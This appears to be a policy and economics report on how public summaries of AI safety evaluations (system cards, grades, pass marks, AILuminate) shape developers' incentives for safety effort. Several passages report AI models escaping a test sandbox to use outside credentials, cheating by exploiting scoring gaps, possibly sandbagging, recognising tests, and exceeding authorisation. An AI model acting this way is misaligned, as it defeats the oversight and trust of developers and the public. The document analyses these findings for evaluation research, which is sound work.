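# Which Public Summaries of AI Evaluation Results Keep Safety Signals Informative

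## What developers publish and how it can reward safety

Companies that build large AI models test them for danger before release and publish some version of what they find. They test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, how it behaves when it works unsupervised, and whether the filters around it hold up against a determined user. An evaluation is a structured test of a model or its safeguards that produces a reportable result. It is self-run if the developer tests its own model and third-party if an outside organisation does the testing. Leading developers collect the results in a system card, which some call a model card, and publish it with the model. The public summary is whatever version of the results outsiders can read, and it may be anywhere from one sentence to two hundred pages long.

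Publication informs people and may also change what developers do. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argued that reporting exposes developers to scrutiny and so gives the less cautious ones a reason to invest more in safety. Outsiders cannot see safety effort, meaning the money, time and delay that a developer puts into making a model safer, so they have to infer it from signals. A signal is published information that appears more often when safety effort is high than when it is low, or the reverse. If customers or regulators then treat careful developers better, those developers have a reputational incentive: they gain from extra effort because other people think better of them. A summary that makes careful and careless developers harder to tell apart weakens this incentive, even if everything in it is true.

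### One system card, from the verdict down

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September and is over 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks less, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

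The card begins with a four-page executive summary that gives verdicts on the most serious risks. Anthropic judges that the model has "CB-1" capabilities in chemical and biological weapons, which means that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of "CB-2", the point at which it could substitute for the rare experts whose skill limits the development of new weapons. On misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less sure. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic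 called this result inconclusive rather than give a verdict, because the targets were simulated people and the test looked saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets nearly the same score.

The results follow the summary and are organized by hazard. The biology chapter separates exercises with human participants from automated tests, and groups the automated tests by the threshold they relate to. The cybersecurity chapter reports four capability tests, then describes what the safeguards cover and how well they withstand attack. Anthropic describes its methods throughout. It states in each section whether it tested Fable or Mythos, and explains that its figures for rival models generally come from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards. The alignment chapter includes a section on what its automated audit might miss and another on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance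 by a model on a test.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, so outside findings fill a small part of the card. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. Another outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, and read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident despite rating it low severity. Relying mostly on in-house testing is normal for the industry. Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

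The card is less detailed than Anthropic's risk report and more detailed than its launch page. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted document from August, lays out the company's case on misalignment claim by claim and then lists its limitations, including the chance that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Most customers probably read no further than the launch page. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the next version, covers safety and alignment after performance and science.

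OpenAI's system cards have a similar structure. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, starts with a change log and a safety overview. For each hazard, it separates the evaluations OpenAI used to reach its verdict from "additional informational assessments". The overviews can also include unfavourable results. In its overview of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that "monitorability" had declined since GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the model's written reasoning had become a poorer guide to misconduct.

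OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives separate sections to the findings of two outside evaluators, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research. Such findings can differ from the developer's own. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's broad biology tests showed a slight decline from the previous model, while one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found both gains and declines. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2's biological and chemical capability "High", and someone who read only that rating would not know that the testers had disagreed about whether capability had risen or fallen.

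### Six levels of detail

How much of this reaches an outsider varies a great deal. Six levels cover the range, from the least detail to the most:

1. Nothing. The developer releases a model, or puts it to work internally, and publishes no safety results.
2. A statement that testing took place. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names UK AISI, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of the new model. From the names alone a reader learns who looked, and nothing about what they saw.
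3. A verdict or grade, such as "High", "low risk" or "CB-1 but not CB-2". The developer has replaced a detailed result by one of a few categories, a step known as coarsening.
4. An aggregate score. Someone has combined many results into one number. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, recorded how often models cheat on tasks by exploiting gaps in the scoring; according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios.
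5. Results by hazard, with conditions and uncertainty. The reader learns what the test was, which version of the model took it, with which safeguards switched on, and how far to trust the number.
6. The underlying evidence: prompts, transcripts, grading rules and data, in enough detail for another team to redo the analysis.

A passage from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by the same blogger, writing as thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, shows how informative results reported by hazard can be. Participants used the model on demanding scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and expert graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, against 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13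 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described subtle and pervasive failures of judgement in the model's work. Because the passage gives evidence of both the model's usefulness and its limits, readers can see why Anthropic weighed the results as it did, or decide that it weighed them badly.

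Even so, a document can give detailed results and a clear verdict without stating a rule that connects them. The same review agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but criticized Anthropic for never explaining "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The levels also describe only what outsiders can read, which may be a single word even when the developer's testing was excellent.

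Developers rarely publish the underlying evidence, and in biology and cybersecurity they have decent reasons not to. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers document their safety evaluations down to the code and data, but only for a restricted set of recipients. Governments, independent experts and other participating developers would see information on risks and safeguards. Only governments would see the commercially sensitive details of how developers build and deploy their models. A developer would have to share its own information to learn about its rivals' risks.

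### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Results also differ in what they measure. Dangerous-capability results measure what a model can do for someone who wants to do harm. Behaviour results measure what the model does of its own accord, such as cheating or breaking rules during a task. Safeguard results measure whether an attacker can get past the barriers around the model, such as classifiers that block requests. Readers judging a developer's safety effort should treat these very differently, and the figures for Mythos 5.2 that Help Net Security collected include all three kinds.

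On capability, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. Skill at finding flaws comes with skill at programming, which every developer pursues for commercial reasons. Defenders also want models that find flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said the new model roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics in Mozilla's scanning campaigns. A cautious company and a reckless one that trained the same model would get the same score, so the higher figure isn't evidence of carelessness. The cautious company might even score higher, because it would try harder to draw out the dangerous ability, using better tools and turning the safeguards off.

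Low capability scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, which takes real effort, but it is also possible that the model is weak, the test is poor, or the model deliberately performed below its ability. In his review of GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz suspected deliberate underperformance, arguing that the slight decline in biology scores best fitted a model that sensed it was being tested. He inferred this from a pattern of results and offered no experiment to confirm it, but the score alone is not enough to rule it out.

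Capability results also matter to safety because they determine how much protection a model needs. Anthropic paired its CB-1 judgement on Mythos 5.1 with a decision to release Fable 5.1 under the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. A high capability score is a reason to look for the safeguard results.

Developers can work on a model's behaviour through training, monitoring and repair. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The model got better at finding vulnerabilities across these versions, so weaker ability does not explain the fall. The fall is what one would expect if Anthropic had worked on the problem.

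However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Part of the drop from 39% to 3.1% may come from models recognising the test, and the published rates do not separate this effect from a real improvement in behaviour.

It is unwise to judge a developer's safety effort from a single behaviour test. In the Gray Swan results that UA.News relayed, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated at a rate of 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But two other Gemini models had the best results on resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. The attacks on those two models had success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%. Because the models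 differ as well as the tests, the figures do not prove that Google DeepMind neglects cheating and works hard on prompt injection.

Safeguard results depend most directly on effort, because somebody had to build the safeguard, but they can be ambiguous. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, which could mean that the filter is more accurate or just looser. Testing it against jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions, would show which. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If the jailbreak tests confirm this, the drop helps legitimate users without reducing safety. The effect of safety effort is plainer with GPT-6.2. OpenAI saw the models' resistance to jailbreaks fall and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which, in Mowshowitz's reading, partly made up for the decline.

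Readers of a safeguard or behaviour result also need to know whether the safeguards were on during the test. Pre-mitigation results describe the model before the developer applies its safeguards, and post-mitigation results describe it afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Without them, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. Quoting that finding without the test condition would make the product look less safe than it is. A summary that covered only the finished product would mislead in the opposite direction, because it would leave out how much the product's safety depends on the added safeguards.

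### Who reads the results, and what they can do about them

A good reputation helps a developer only if the people who hold that opinion have something to give or withhold, as business customers do with their contracts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for these customers, and this competition gives customers some leverage. However, customers care about a narrower set of problems than safety in general. OpenAI had dropped the previous update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling the user what it had done. A customer would notice both faults in its own work. Help with a biological weapon harms strangers, and a customer who never sees that harm has less reason to pay to prevent it. Some customers may even reward whichever model blocks the fewest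 requests.

Regulators can open an investigation, impose conditions on a release or leave a company alone. They are also the audience best placed to demand more than the public sees, if they have the expertise to use it. Kolt and colleagues wrote that a government body in this role needs the means to keep secrets, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. They thought requiring developers to report evaluation results could deter them from sacrificing safety for speed.

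Investors supply developers with capital and set its price. Bloomberg reported that when GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. With this much money involved, even a small change in investors' view of a company's safety could be worth more than a safety team costs. Bloomberg did not show that any investor changed an offer because of a system card, and investors may well care more about the risk of a halted launch than about the hazard behind it.

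Workers can join a developer, stay, leave or complain in public. Employees already know much more than any card contains, so a published result probably matters most to people deciding whether to apply, and to employees who want to hold managers to their statements.

The press and independent commentators don't offer developers money, but they influence the other audiences, most of whom never open a system card. They shorten the results again, often to a headline. They can also reward candour. When OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), Mowshowitz wrote "Kudos to OpenAI for admitting this rather than dodging". If readers punished every unwelcome disclosure equally, whatever its cause, developers would learn to disclose less.

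### A model of reputation

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) gives the standard account of how reputation can motivate effort that nobody observes. A manager whose future pay depends on how able people think he is will work hard today, even without a bonus for it, because good results make him look able. The same reasoning applies to a developer and its published safety results.

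Suppose that the developer publishes a score s, and that a higher score means a safer result:

s = θ + e + ε

Here θ (theta) is the developer's lasting quality, meaning the competence of its safety staff, its habits, and how seriously its managers take safety. The safety effort it puts into this particular model is e, and ε (epsilon) is noise, which covers everything else that affects the score, such as an unlucky choice of test questions. Outsiders see the score s but none of its three parts. They care about θ because it carries over to the developer's next model.

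Before the score comes out, readers hold some opinion of the developer's quality. Set that starting opinion at zero, so that θ measures how far the truth departs from it. Readers also expect a certain amount of effort, e*. When they see the score they subtract the effort they expected, and they treat what remains, s − e*, as a mixture of quality and luck. If quality and noise both follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of quality is a fixed share of that remainder. Readers therefore revise their opinion by

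β(s − e*), where β = var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(ε))

The variance, var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. β (beta) lies between 0 and 1 and can be thought of as how much readers trust the score. It is close to 1 when developers differ a lot in quality and the score contains little noise, and close to 0 when the noise is much larger than those differences.

One more unit of effort by the developer raises the score by one unit. Readers cannot see the extra effort, so they attribute the higher score partly to quality, and their opinion rises by β. Each unit of better opinion is worth R to the developer, in contracts, capital or freedom from regulators. That benefit arrives later, so the developer multiplies it by δ (delta), the weight it gives to the future. The gain from one more unit of effort is δRβ, and the developer adds effort until the cost of the next unit equals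 that gain.

Let the cost of effort be e²/2, so that the next unit costs e, and let δR = 1. The developer then chooses e = β. If quality and noise have equal variance, β is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so effort is 0.5. If the noise has four times the variance of quality, β is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so effort is 0.2. The extra noise in the published score reduces effort by 60%, even though the developer's costs and readers are the same in both cases.

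Readers in this model work out how much effort the incentive will produce and subtract it from the score, so on average they are not deceived, and hard work does not raise the developer's reputation above what they expected. The incentive still works because a developer that cut its effort would lose more in reputation than it saved in effort costs. With equal variances, cutting effort from 0.5 to 0.3 would save 0.08 in effort costs (0.125 less 0.045). The developer's score would drop by 0.2, and readers would attribute half of that drop to poor quality, so it would lose 0.1 in reputation. Raising effort to 0.7 would also leave it worse off, because it would gain 0.1 in reputation but add 0.12 in effort costs.

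Like more noise, a smaller var(θ) lowers β, and var(θ) is small when everyone feels sure about a developer's quality. If var(θ) falls to a quarter of the noise variance, β is again 0.2. Holmström explains in this way why effort tends to fade over a career, because one more good result hardly changes people's minds once they have made them up. Safety at an AI company is perhaps less settled than a manager's talent, since senior staff leave and priorities shift under competition, so some uncertainty would remain.

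The model assumes that people who can reward developers look at the score. If they don't, R and the incentive are both zero. Whether readers of published ratings do respond to them is an empirical question. Readers also have to judge roughly how noisy the score is, because if they trust a noisy score too much, they will reward developers for luck.

The developer must also value future payoffs. A developer that believes the next six months will decide the whole contest has a low δ, and a clear system card will not make up for that, however clear it is. An approaching share sale could have the opposite effect, because opinion of the developer would soon affect how much its shares sell for.

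Effort must also be able to raise the score, which depends on whether the test measures capability, behaviour or safeguards. If the score is s = θ + ke + ε, where k is the amount by which a unit of effort raises it, then with the same costs as before, effort becomes δRβk. For a test of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities, k is near zero, so publishing the result more precisely would add almost no incentive. A well-made jailbreak test has a large k. At k = 0.5, with equal variances and δR = 1, effort is 0.25, half of what it would be at k = 1.

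A high k doesn't help if developers put their effort into the score rather than into safety. The formula includes only one kind of effort, but a real developer can train its model on situations that resemble the test, or end up with a model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test. Kumari reported on an Anthropic paper of November 2026 which argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in realistic conversations. A developer that improved its model's refusals to single prompts would earn a reputation for safety while doing little about longer conversations, where problems may start. The formula also assumes that developers publish every score, but they can leave out bad ones.

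The choice of summary can change k even when the test stays the same. The rate of sandbox-breaking fell from 21% in Mythos 5.1 to 3.1% in Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous misbehaviour "low" both times. Anthropic bases that verdict on much more than one test, so it may have been right not to change it. But k for the verdict was zero over that range, so people who read only the verdict had no reason to think better of the company for the improvement.

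## Grades, thresholds and pass marks

Anthropic's verdict of "low" for both models is an example of coarsening. A report coarsens a score when the score determines the report, but several different scores lead to the same report. Giving a pass to every score of 75 or more coarsens the score, as does using a five-grade scale or rounding to the nearest ten.

David Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) explains why replacing an exact score with a grade never adds information. A reader who has the score can convert it into a grade and act as they would have with the grade alone, so the score is at least as useful for every decision, whatever the reader's goals. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one report is at least as useful as another for every decision, someone who holds only the first can reproduce the second by discarding detail or adding random noise.

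Blackwell's comparison assumes that the facts do not change with how they are reported. Safety scores can change, because they depend partly on developers' effort, and developers choose that effort knowing how the results will appear. A grade that leaves readers worse informed might therefore make developers work either less hard or harder.

### How much of the incentive a grade keeps

The calculation below extends Holmström's model of reputation to quantify the effect. The extension is original to this report, not a published result.

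As before, the score is s = θ + e + ε (quality plus effort plus noise), and both quality and noise follow a bell curve. The developer values each unit of improvement in readers' opinion equally. Suppose readers now see only a grade. They calculate the average score of developers with that grade, E[s | grade], and treat it as they would an exact score.

One more unit of effort moves the whole bell curve of possible scores up by one unit. If readers see the exact score, the number they see rises by one unit on average. If they see a grade, what matters is how far E[s | grade] rises on average. For a bell curve, a small upward shift changes the average of any function of the score by the covariance of that function with the score, divided by the variance of the score. (Covariance measures how closely two quantities move together.) Because E[s | grade] is the average of s within each grade, its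 covariance with s equals its own variance. The grade therefore keeps this share of the incentive that the exact score would give:

share kept = Var(E[s | grade]) / Var(s)

The share is 1 for exact scores and 0 if everyone gets the same grade. Grading preserves the incentive through differences between grades but discards differences within a grade.

With pass or fail, the same result comes from multiplying the reward for passing by the extra chance of passing. Put the pass mark z standard deviations from the average score, where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at the mark and Φ(z) the share of scores below it. Developers that pass score φ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)) standard deviations above the average, and those that fail score φ(z)/Φ(z) below it. The gap between the two groups is φ(z)/(Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))). A little more effort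 raises the chance of passing by φ(z) for each standard deviation it adds to the score. The product is

share kept = φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

If the pass mark is at the average, half of developers pass, φ is 0.399, and the share of the incentive that survives is 0.159/0.25, or about 64%. If the mark is two standard deviations below the average, 98% pass. Failing then reflects very badly on a developer, because the average failing score is 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, but extra effort is very unlikely to change the result, so only 13% of the incentive survives. In the earlier example with equal variances, the developer chose effort of 0.5 under the exact score. A pass mark at the average reduces this to 0.32, and a mark two standard deviations lower reduces it to 0.07.

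| What readers see | How scores divide | Share of incentive kept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | no grouping | 100% |
| Pass mark at the average | 50% pass | 64% |
| Pass mark 1 standard deviation below | 84% pass | 44% |
| Pass mark 2 standard deviations below | 98% pass | 13% |
| Three well-placed grades | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% |
| Four well-placed grades | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% |
| Five well-placed grades | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% |
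| Five grades with cut points at 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 standard deviations below | 98% in the top grade | 13% |

The placement of the cut points matters more than their number. Replacing a pass mark at the average with five well-placed grades adds 28 percentage points, while lowering that pass mark by two standard deviations removes 51. The badly placed five-grade scale in the last row keeps about a fifth as much incentive as a single mark in the middle, even though it looks more detailed. Setting the mark so high that only 2% pass does as much damage as setting it too low, since the formula again gives 13%.

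These shares assume that readers respond equally strongly to a score and a grade. This understates the effect of grades, because many people who would never open a table of results will notice a grade. A pass mark at the average matches the exact score if it increases the reward from readers by 57%, and five well-placed grades need an increase of only 9%. A mark that 98% of developers pass would need the reward to be more than seven times as large. The shares also assume that a gain in reputation is worth the same at every level. If a government bought only from developers above a certain level of quality, a gain at that level would be worth more, and the formula would no longer hold.

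### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe its grading method in *AILUMINATE*. The benchmark sends each chatbot a large set of prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable replies in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. A group of AI models then classifies each reply as acceptable or violating. The score is the percentage of violating replies, so a lower score is better.

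Only the top grade has a fixed cut-off. The others compare the chatbot with a reference system. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives grades for 15 systems in English, most of them released in 2024:

| Grade | Rate of violating replies | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | no more than 0.1% | 0 |
| Very Good | no more than half the reference rate | 4 |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 8 |
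| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 2 |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate | 1 |

The overall grade uses all the replies together. A grade for a single hazard follows the same rules but uses only the replies to that hazard's prompts.

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring small models with fairly open weights (under 15 billion parameters and available to download) and using the worse of their two results. As small open models improve, the reference rate falls and every grade below Excellent becomes harder to earn. This helps keep the cut points near the middle of the field, where they should be under the formula. But an unchanged model's grade can drop, so readers cannot use the grades to track progress over several years.

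Judging by a bell curve fitted to the 15 English grades, the scale would keep roughly 83% of the incentive, close to the 88% that four grades can keep at best. The true figure could be quite different, because there are so few systems and their violation rates may not follow a bell curve. Still, the scale clearly separates the systems better than a mark that nearly all of them pass.

However, the "Good" band is wide. A developer could cut its model's violation rate by about two-thirds, from 1.49 to 0.51 times the reference rate, without changing its grade. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters all received "Good". The "Excellent" grade does little to motivate developers in the short run because no tested system met its cut-off, which Ghosh and colleagues deliberately set at that level to encourage progress.

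Adding a safeguard can raise a model's grade. Mistral's large model and its 8-billion-parameter model each earned "Fair" when MLCommons tested them without output moderation, a filter that checks replies before the user sees them. With the filter, both earned "Good". A customer who read only the grades would have a reason to prefer the filtered versions, and that kind of preference gives developers a commercial reason to work on safety.

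Measurement error weakens this reward. Ghosh and colleagues believe that the largest source of error is the automatic classifier, which they designed to miss few violations and which therefore often flags acceptable replies. The same bias affects the reference systems' scores, which cancels part of the error, but the uncertainty around a result can still span several grades. Two systems at 1.49 and 1.51 times the reference rate would get different grades, though the difference may be pure chance. Exact scores contain the same error, but readers who see them with their margins of error can tell that the two systems are practically equal.

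MLCommons accepts these losses because the overall grade is for people without technical training who face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a system. The hazard grades are for experts. People who rely on the overall grade need to know how mild the test is. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker who adapted to a specific model would get far more unsafe replies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models earned "Very Good" or "Good" under ordinary use, but that every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts. MLCommons has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, but removes the names of the systems from its results while the test is in development. The results can therefore inform researchers but cannot affect any developer's reputation.

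### Thresholds that developers apply to themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic grade their own models by the danger they could pose. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological weapons work similarly.

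A threshold of this kind is a sensible tool for deciding how much protection a model needs, since that decision has only a few possible answers. But it is a poor guide to safety effort, because the verdict describes capability, which can be the same for careful and careless developers, and because the bands are very wide. A model could progress most of the way from helping a novice to replacing an expert while its published verdict stayed at "CB-1 but not CB-2". If every leading model is in that band, the verdict preserves none of the incentive for safety effort, because it is the same for all of them.

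A threshold gives a developer whose model is just below it a strong incentive to stay there, because crossing it obliges the developer to build safeguards or delay a release. The developer could stay below by removing dangerous material from the training data, which makes the model safer, or by testing less thoroughly. Outsiders who saw only the verdict would not know which it had done. Seeing the results and the rule that turns them into a verdict would help them tell, but Mowshowitz found that rule missing for CB-2.

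Anthropic has changed its rating of misalignment risk at least once, from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. The change was informative and unwelcome, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But readers cannot tell from the two ratings whether the risk rose a great deal or just enough to cross a boundary.

### Scores near the ceiling

A precise score can be as uninformative as a poorly designed grade if the test is too easy. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page for comparing the company's models, published results for refusing forbidden requests, resisting jailbreaks, avoiding factual errors and following instructions in the right order of priority. eWeek reported that most models scored 0.99 out of 1 on refusing harmful prompts, and that a few older ones scored slightly less.

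Scores like these hide further improvement. At two decimal places, models that produce unsafe output on 1.4% and 0.6% of the prompts both score 0.99, even though the first fails more than twice as often. More decimal places would help only a little, because with so few failures, a handful of unusual prompts or automatic grading mistakes could determine which model ranks higher. In terms of the formula, saturation is like a pass mark so far below the average that almost every model passes.

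Other tests on the same page separated the models much better than the refusal results, which made them look almost identical. Scores on StrongReject, an academic set of jailbreaks, ranged from 0.23 to 0.85. OpenAI's measure for this test was how safe a model remained against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt, so a few weak defences were enough to lower the score. Jailbreaks written by people were easier to resist, with scores from 0.90 to 1.00.

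OpenAI acknowledged on the hub that older tests can stop showing meaningful differences, and said it updates its methods for this reason. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI called its standard test of forbidden content "relatively saturated" and no longer a useful signal of small changes. The third-party tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub* reports that by February 2026 the hub had added a newer set of tests called Production Benchmarks, which rely heavily on multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site now lists system cards and updates for individual releases, including an October 2026 addendum for GPT-6 Luna, and readers have to open the cards to compare models there.

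A developer can fix coarsening caused by a bad pass mark without running new tests, by choosing a better mark or publishing the scores. To fix saturation, it has to build a harder test, because the old results never contained the missing information.

### When a coarse grade makes developers work harder

Economists have found several situations in which more detail leads to less effort, although everything so far suggests that it leads to more.

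Suppose each developer's reputation is the score readers expect it to have. Half of the developers score 100 without effort. The rest score 60, or 80 if they make an effort that is as bad for them as losing 25 points of reputation. If readers see exact scores, a weaker developer gains only 20 points of reputation by making the effort, so it stays at 60.

Now suppose that an outside body publishes only whether each developer reached 75. If all the weaker developers make the effort, everyone passes, and readers value each developer at 90, the average of 100 and 80. They would value a failing developer at 60. Passing is therefore worth 30 points, more than the cost of 25, so the weaker developers make the effort. They would do so even if readers expected them not to, because readers would then value a passing developer at 100, and passing would be worth 40 points.

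The average score rises from 80 to 90. The strongest developers lose, because readers now value them at 90 instead of 100, while the weaker ones end up with 65 points after costs, up from 60. The effort costs an average of 12.5 points per developer but raises scores by only 10. It is worthwhile only if safety also helps people who have no part in the reward, and helps them by at least a quarter of the value readers already pay for. This seems likely in AI safety, since most possible victims of a weapon are not customers of the company whose model helped to make it.

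The example works only under fairly strict conditions. Weaker developers couldn't reach a pass mark of 85, and they would reach 60 without trying. There must also be enough strong developers to make a pass valuable. If fewer than a quarter of developers are strong, some of the weaker ones stop trying. If one in ten is strong, only a third of the weaker ones try.

The hardest condition to meet is that strong developers cannot publish their own scores. If those with 100 did so convincingly, readers would conclude that a pass without a score meant 80. The reward for effort would fall back to 20, and the weaker developers would stop making the effort. A company that already publishes a 200-page system card could easily distinguish itself this way. Preventing this would require a common disclosure rule, or tests whose detailed results only the outside body knew.

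In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2026) worked out more generally when a rating should hide differences. In their model, an intermediary sees a noisy result and decides how much of it to show to a market, which then pays the rated person or firm according to the quality it expects. They consider ratings in which a better result never earns a lower reward. Such a rating can only average the values the market would have assigned to different results, so it always reduces the spread of rewards. Whether this helps depends on how effort changes the results.

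In the standard case, a higher result is always stronger evidence of effort. Any averaging of results then weakens the reward for effort, and Saeedi and Shourideh prove that full disclosure produces the most effort. The bell-curve model is an example of this case, because effort moves the curve up without changing its shape. This is why the share in the formula can never exceed 100%.

Effort can also widen the range of results. Ambitious research may lead to a breakthrough or an embarrassing failure, so a very poor result can be a sign that someone tried. In this case, the rating that produces the most effort groups the poor results together and shows the good ones exactly. In one of the paper's examples, effort increases the average result and its spread in equal proportion, and the best rating groups the bottom 56% of results. If the spread is four times as large as the average, it groups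 the bottom 75%.

The third case is work that makes results more consistent, such as maintenance. A very high result is then due more to luck than to care, while a very low one suggests neglect. The best rating therefore shows poor results in detail and groups the good ones together.

Much safeguard work resembles maintenance, because monitoring and repair aim to prevent rare bad failures. If the comparison is right, there is a case for publishing failures in full and grouping all good results into one category. Anthropic's misalignment verdict has worked a little like such a rating, since incidents worsened it and a large improvement on one test did not change it. New training methods for safety are closer to research, where the theory would favor hiding differences among poor results. But that conclusion is based only on effort. Users and regulators also need to know how badly a model did,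 and Saeedi and Shourideh do not account for any harm from leaving them uninformed.

Their paper also covers what they call window dressing, where developers raise the score without improving safety, for example by training on situations that resemble the test. If real work and window dressing affect the distribution of scores in exactly the same way, no rating can encourage one without encouraging the other, and the test itself has to change. If scores in some parts of the range are more informative about real work than others, the best rating can group results at one end even in the standard case. Which end depends on the relative costs of real work and window dressing, and on whether window dressing mainly raises the average or increases the spread. The rating should group the low scores when window dressing mainly raises the average and is the cheaper way to do so. It should group the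 high scores when window dressing has more effect on the spread. Applying this rule to AI evaluations requires estimates of both effects, so it does not yet justify any particular scale.

Competition for rank is another reason to use broad grades. Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos's *Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?* (2010) considers students who care mainly about their position in the class. With exact marks, a gifted student stays ahead of weaker ones without working. Broad grades can put that student level with a weaker one who works, so both have a reason to try. Dubey and Geanakoplos found that when abilities differ widely, the best scheme based on absolute marks is always coarse and gives out fewer A's than there are top students. AI developers compete for some of the same customers, so rank probably matters to them too, though it isn't their only concern because a regulator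 can act against every developer at once.

Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* (2018) argues that the public can learn more from coarse grades for many producers than from exact scores for a few. If a certifier publishes exact scores, producers of middling quality may stay away because a mediocre score would embarrass them, but a simple pass attracts them. This is consistent with Blackwell's result, which compares two reports on the same producers, because here the choice of report changes who takes part.

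The argument fits voluntary testing of AI models, though broad grades are not always enough to persuade developers to take part. The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded three systems and listed three others, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out their results.

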